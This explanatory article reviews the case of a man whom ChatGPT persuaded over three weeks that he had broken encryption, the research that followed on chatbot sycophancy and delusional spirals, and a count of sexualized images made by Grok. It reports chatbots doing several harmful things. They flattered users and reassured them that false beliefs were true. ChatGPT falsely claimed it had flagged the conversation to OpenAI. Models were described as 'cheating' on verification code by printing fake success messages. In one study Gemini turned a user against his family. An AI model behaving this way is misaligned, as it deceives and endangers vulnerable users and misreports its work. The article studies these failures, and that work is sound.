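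### Three weeks with "Lawrence"

In May 2025 Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. The conversation moved on to the nature of mathematics and reality, and he spent 300 hours on it over 21 days. He named the chatbot Lawrence. Its replies credited him with inventing a new branch of mathematics, and then with using it to break the encryption that protects payments and private messages.

If that had been true, computer security everywhere would have been at risk. ChatGPT told Brooks he had to prevent a disaster, so he emailed security professionals and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency. When people did not respond, ChatGPT said they were silent because his findings were so severe, and told him at least one security agency was probably watching him. His friends were excited but lacked the expertise to check the mathematics.

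Brooks asked more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and ChatGPT reassured him every time. He finally described it to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". "I cried, I screamed, I freaked out," he recalled in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*.

The transcript ran to over a million words, or about 67 hours of reading. According to the Online News Association, the reporters used AI to map the themes across its 3,000-odd pages. They also read hundreds of pages themselves and showed them to experts. The whole transcript mattered because Brooks had repeatedly asked for a reality check, and a short excerpt might have made him look merely gullible.

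One of the experts was Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who was not convinced by the supposed breakthroughs. Tao explained that when a language model is asked to write code to verify something, it will often "just cheat". For instance, a program meant to break encryption might already contain the answer, or print a success message without decrypting anything. Someone who can't read the code sees only that it ran and reported success.

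### Flattery and staying in character

Helen Toner, a director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, identified two causes. The first is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its users. Training can encourage it, because people tend to like agreeable answers and companies want them to come back. In April 2025, the month before Brooks asked about pi, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to its GPT-4o model for being too sycophantic.

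The second is commitment to a role. Toner compared the chatbot to an improv actor who builds on a scene and finds it hard to leave. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own replies. Once ChatGPT had called Brooks brilliant, that praise became part of the text it had to continue. After hundreds of messages about a world-changing discovery, another in the same vein fits better than one calling it nonsense. Even "Is this real?" can be treated as part of the story. ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats probably made this worse, because opening a new chat did not fully remove the earlier context.

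A chatbot that is only sycophantic would go along with a delusion from the first message, while one that gets stuck in a role would become less reliable as the conversation grew. Gemini's blunt answer fits the second pattern, since it was given the story without the three weeks of conversation behind it.

Hill and Freedman tested this by giving other chatbots longer excerpts from the conversation. In one, Brooks wrote that he had never doubted Lawrence and had not eaten that day. The other chatbots were sycophantic in similar ways, so the problem was not unique to ChatGPT. But the excerpts included ChatGPT's flattery, so the test could not separate the effect of their length from that of their content. Chatbots' answers also vary between attempts, so a handful of bad replies would not show how often they happen.

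Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, gave the reporters a similar explanation. According to a summary by Longreads (2025), she said that in a long conversation a chatbot can have trouble recognizing that it has wandered into absurd territory and correcting course.

### A disputed diagnosis and OpenAI's reply

Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist who runs a mental health lab at Stanford, reviewed Brooks's conversations and saw signs of "a manic episode with psychotic features". Brooks's therapist does not think he is psychotic or delusional. These assessments may not conflict, because Vasan was judging what he wrote in May, while the therapist first saw him in July, after he had stopped believing the story.

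Brooks calls it AI psychosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether the condition should count as a distinct clinical entity, notes that it is not a recognized diagnosis and that researchers have not established that chatbots cause it. Psychiatrists usually define a delusion as a belief that stays fixed when evidence contradicts it. Brooks's case is hard to classify because he kept asking for evidence and gave up the belief when he got some.

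OpenAI told the reporters that it was "focused on getting scenarios like role play right" and was improving its models with advice from mental health experts. It had announced that week that ChatGPT would get better at detecting distress, and it released a new model, GPT-5, which it described as less sycophantic. By its own measurements, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* recounts that some users had become so attached to GPT-4o that OpenAI restored it within days. The company did not retire it until February 2026.

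The Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, as the Columbia Journalism Review noted, and was still in court with them when the article appeared. A reader might reasonably wonder whether the paper was harsher on OpenAI than it would have been on a company it wasn't suing. But the main evidence was a transcript from Brooks, and the reporters also found fault with other chatbots.

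### One transcript and later research

The transcript showed that ChatGPT could reassure Brooks, a man with no history of mental illness, dozens of times that a fantasy was true. It also showed the order of events. But a single transcript can't show how often this happens, or whether Brooks would have had some kind of crisis that spring without a chatbot.

Figures on how common such cases are have their own problems. The Wall Street Journal searched 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online and found dozens with delusional claims that the user seemed to believe, Platformer reported. That is a small share, but users chose which conversations to post, so the sample may not be representative. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that comes to 560,000 people, though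 many may have been ill for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned in a post quoted by Santa Clara University that AI companies are more inclined to publish findings that reflect well on them.

Adler also studied the whole Brooks transcript, and *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) described the results. After Brooks realized what had happened, ChatGPT told him that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI and had submitted "multiple critical flags" for human review, although it had no ability to do so. The messages were so insistent that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, asked the company whether the feature existed.

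Adler also found failures by OpenAI. The company had classifiers, programs that sort messages into categories, that could detect when ChatGPT was validating a user too much, but he said it had not connected them to the rest of its safety system. When Brooks wrote to customer support about the psychological harm, the replies included advice on personalization settings. OpenAI responded that Brooks had used an earlier version and that ChatGPT now encourages breaks during long sessions. Adler read the same transcript as Hill and Freedman, so his work supports their account of this case but does not add a second case. It also covers what OpenAI could have noticed at the time, which Toner's two causes leave out.

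Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied more people in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collecting 391,562 messages from 19 users who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. They used a language model to mark which of 28 behaviours each message contained, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be conscious.

Brooks's experience was typical in some ways. Nine of the 19 users had developed pseudoscientific theories with a chatbot, and the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages. But only three users felt that someone was watching them, and only two felt a need to take their discoveries to the authorities. The median conversation was 14 messages long, but the mean was about 82, so a minority of very long conversations accounted for much of the material.

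The study's main figure for sycophancy is less certain. It is more than 80% of chatbot messages in the text but more than 70% in a chart caption, perhaps because the chart gives every user equal weight, however much they wrote. Both figures include messages that merely summarize what the user said, as an ordinary helpful reply might, and those made up 36.3% of chatbot messages.

The model's labels were also imperfect. Moore and colleagues compared them with their own using kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The overall score was 0.566, close to the 0.613 among the researchers. It was only 0.08 for chatbots misrepresenting their abilities, the kind of falsehood Adler found, so the study isn't reliable evidence of how common that is.

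The study had no comparison group of ordinary users, and Moore and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the chatbots' behaviour caused the harm. Some participants had already appeared in news stories. In the acknowledgements, Moore and colleagues thank Brooks for helping to find participants and disclose a gift from OpenAI.

### Do chatbots get worse as a conversation grows?

In a study released in April 2026, Luke Nicholls, a doctoral student at the City University of New York, and colleagues there and at King's College London varied the length of a conversation, which they could not have done with the Brooks transcript or the 19 users' logs. They invented a user called Lee, who came to believe that the world was a computer simulation, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*. They tested five models with Lee's messages at three points: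 with no earlier conversation, after 50 turns and after all 116.

GPT-4o changed much as Toner's second explanation would predict. With no conversation history, it replied that it had no emotions or consciousness. After the full conversation, it called itself "an emergent mind" that existed because of its exchanges with Lee. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast also did badly. When Lee wanted to write to his family, Gemini warned that they might try to medicate him and that this "would threaten us". This model was newer than the one Brooks could have used in May 2025, but its failure suggests that Gemini helped Brooks because it was new to the conversation, not because Google had built a safer chatbot.

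GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became more cautious as the conversation continued. GPT-5.2 refused to help Lee present the simulation to his family as fact and offered to draft a letter about how overwhelmed he felt. A long conversation doesn't have to make a chatbot less safe. Hill and Freedman had found a real weakness in the chatbots of mid-2025, but companies could reduce it.

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) considered the Lee experiment too small and too loosely controlled, because it covered only five models and its script adapted to the conversation. They sent the same 30 messages, one a day, to 15 models. The messages came from an imaginary man who was slowly becoming psychotic and whose suspicions included AI. Four trained psychology students rated each reply.

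| Model | First day it treated the problem as a possible mental health issue | Days on which it advised stepping away from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 24 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Never | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | 0 |

Two versions of Claude Sonnet were at nearly opposite ends of the range, so knowing which company made a chatbot helps little in predicting how it will behave. People can also disagree about which response is best. GPT-5.1 Instant recognized the problem early but kept offering its own support. Sterna and colleagues criticized this, but also thought Claude Haiku 4.5 was too quick to treat the man as ill and send him away.

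Each model had only one conversation, so some of the differences may be luck. A fixed script makes the comparison fairer but less realistic, because the man gets worse whatever the chatbot writes. Brooks did change his mind when he got a sceptical answer, and a fixed script can't measure that effect.

### Counting Grok's images

Freedman next investigated images altered by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real women and children, for instance by removing their clothes, and it posted the results publicly. Kate Conger, Freedman and Stuart A. Thompson set out to count these images, and The New York Times published their article on January 22, 2026. 512 Pixels' *Time Flies When You're Peddling Filth* quotes its main findings.

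Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The journalists collected 525,000 images and ran two computer vision models on them, one to detect women and the other to detect sexualized content. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, likely contained sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made its own estimate, which The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* sets out:

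| | The Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images analysed | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| What they counted | Sexualized images of women | Sexualized images of men, women or children |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

Chance can't explain the gap. If both samples were random, the margin of error would be about 0.1 percentage points for the Times and 0.7 for the Center. The Center counted more kinds of image, and the two groups may also have defined "sexualized" differently. Requiring an image to pass two detectors tends to lower the Times's count. False alarms would raise it, so "at least" is justified only if the journalists kept them rare.

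Both totals count images, not victims. One woman may appear in many images, and software that detects women and sexualized content doesn't show whether the person is real or agreed to the picture. Even the lower estimate averages 200,000 images a day, far too many to count by hand.

In both investigations, Freedman relied on AI to expose harm from AI, which he described to the Stanford Journalism Program as an "uncomfortable space". But he also said that AI, used with principles and care, can help people "tell more ambitious stories". The labels in Moore and colleagues' study matched the researchers' judgement in only 77.9% of their test sample, which gives some idea of how much checking such work needs.
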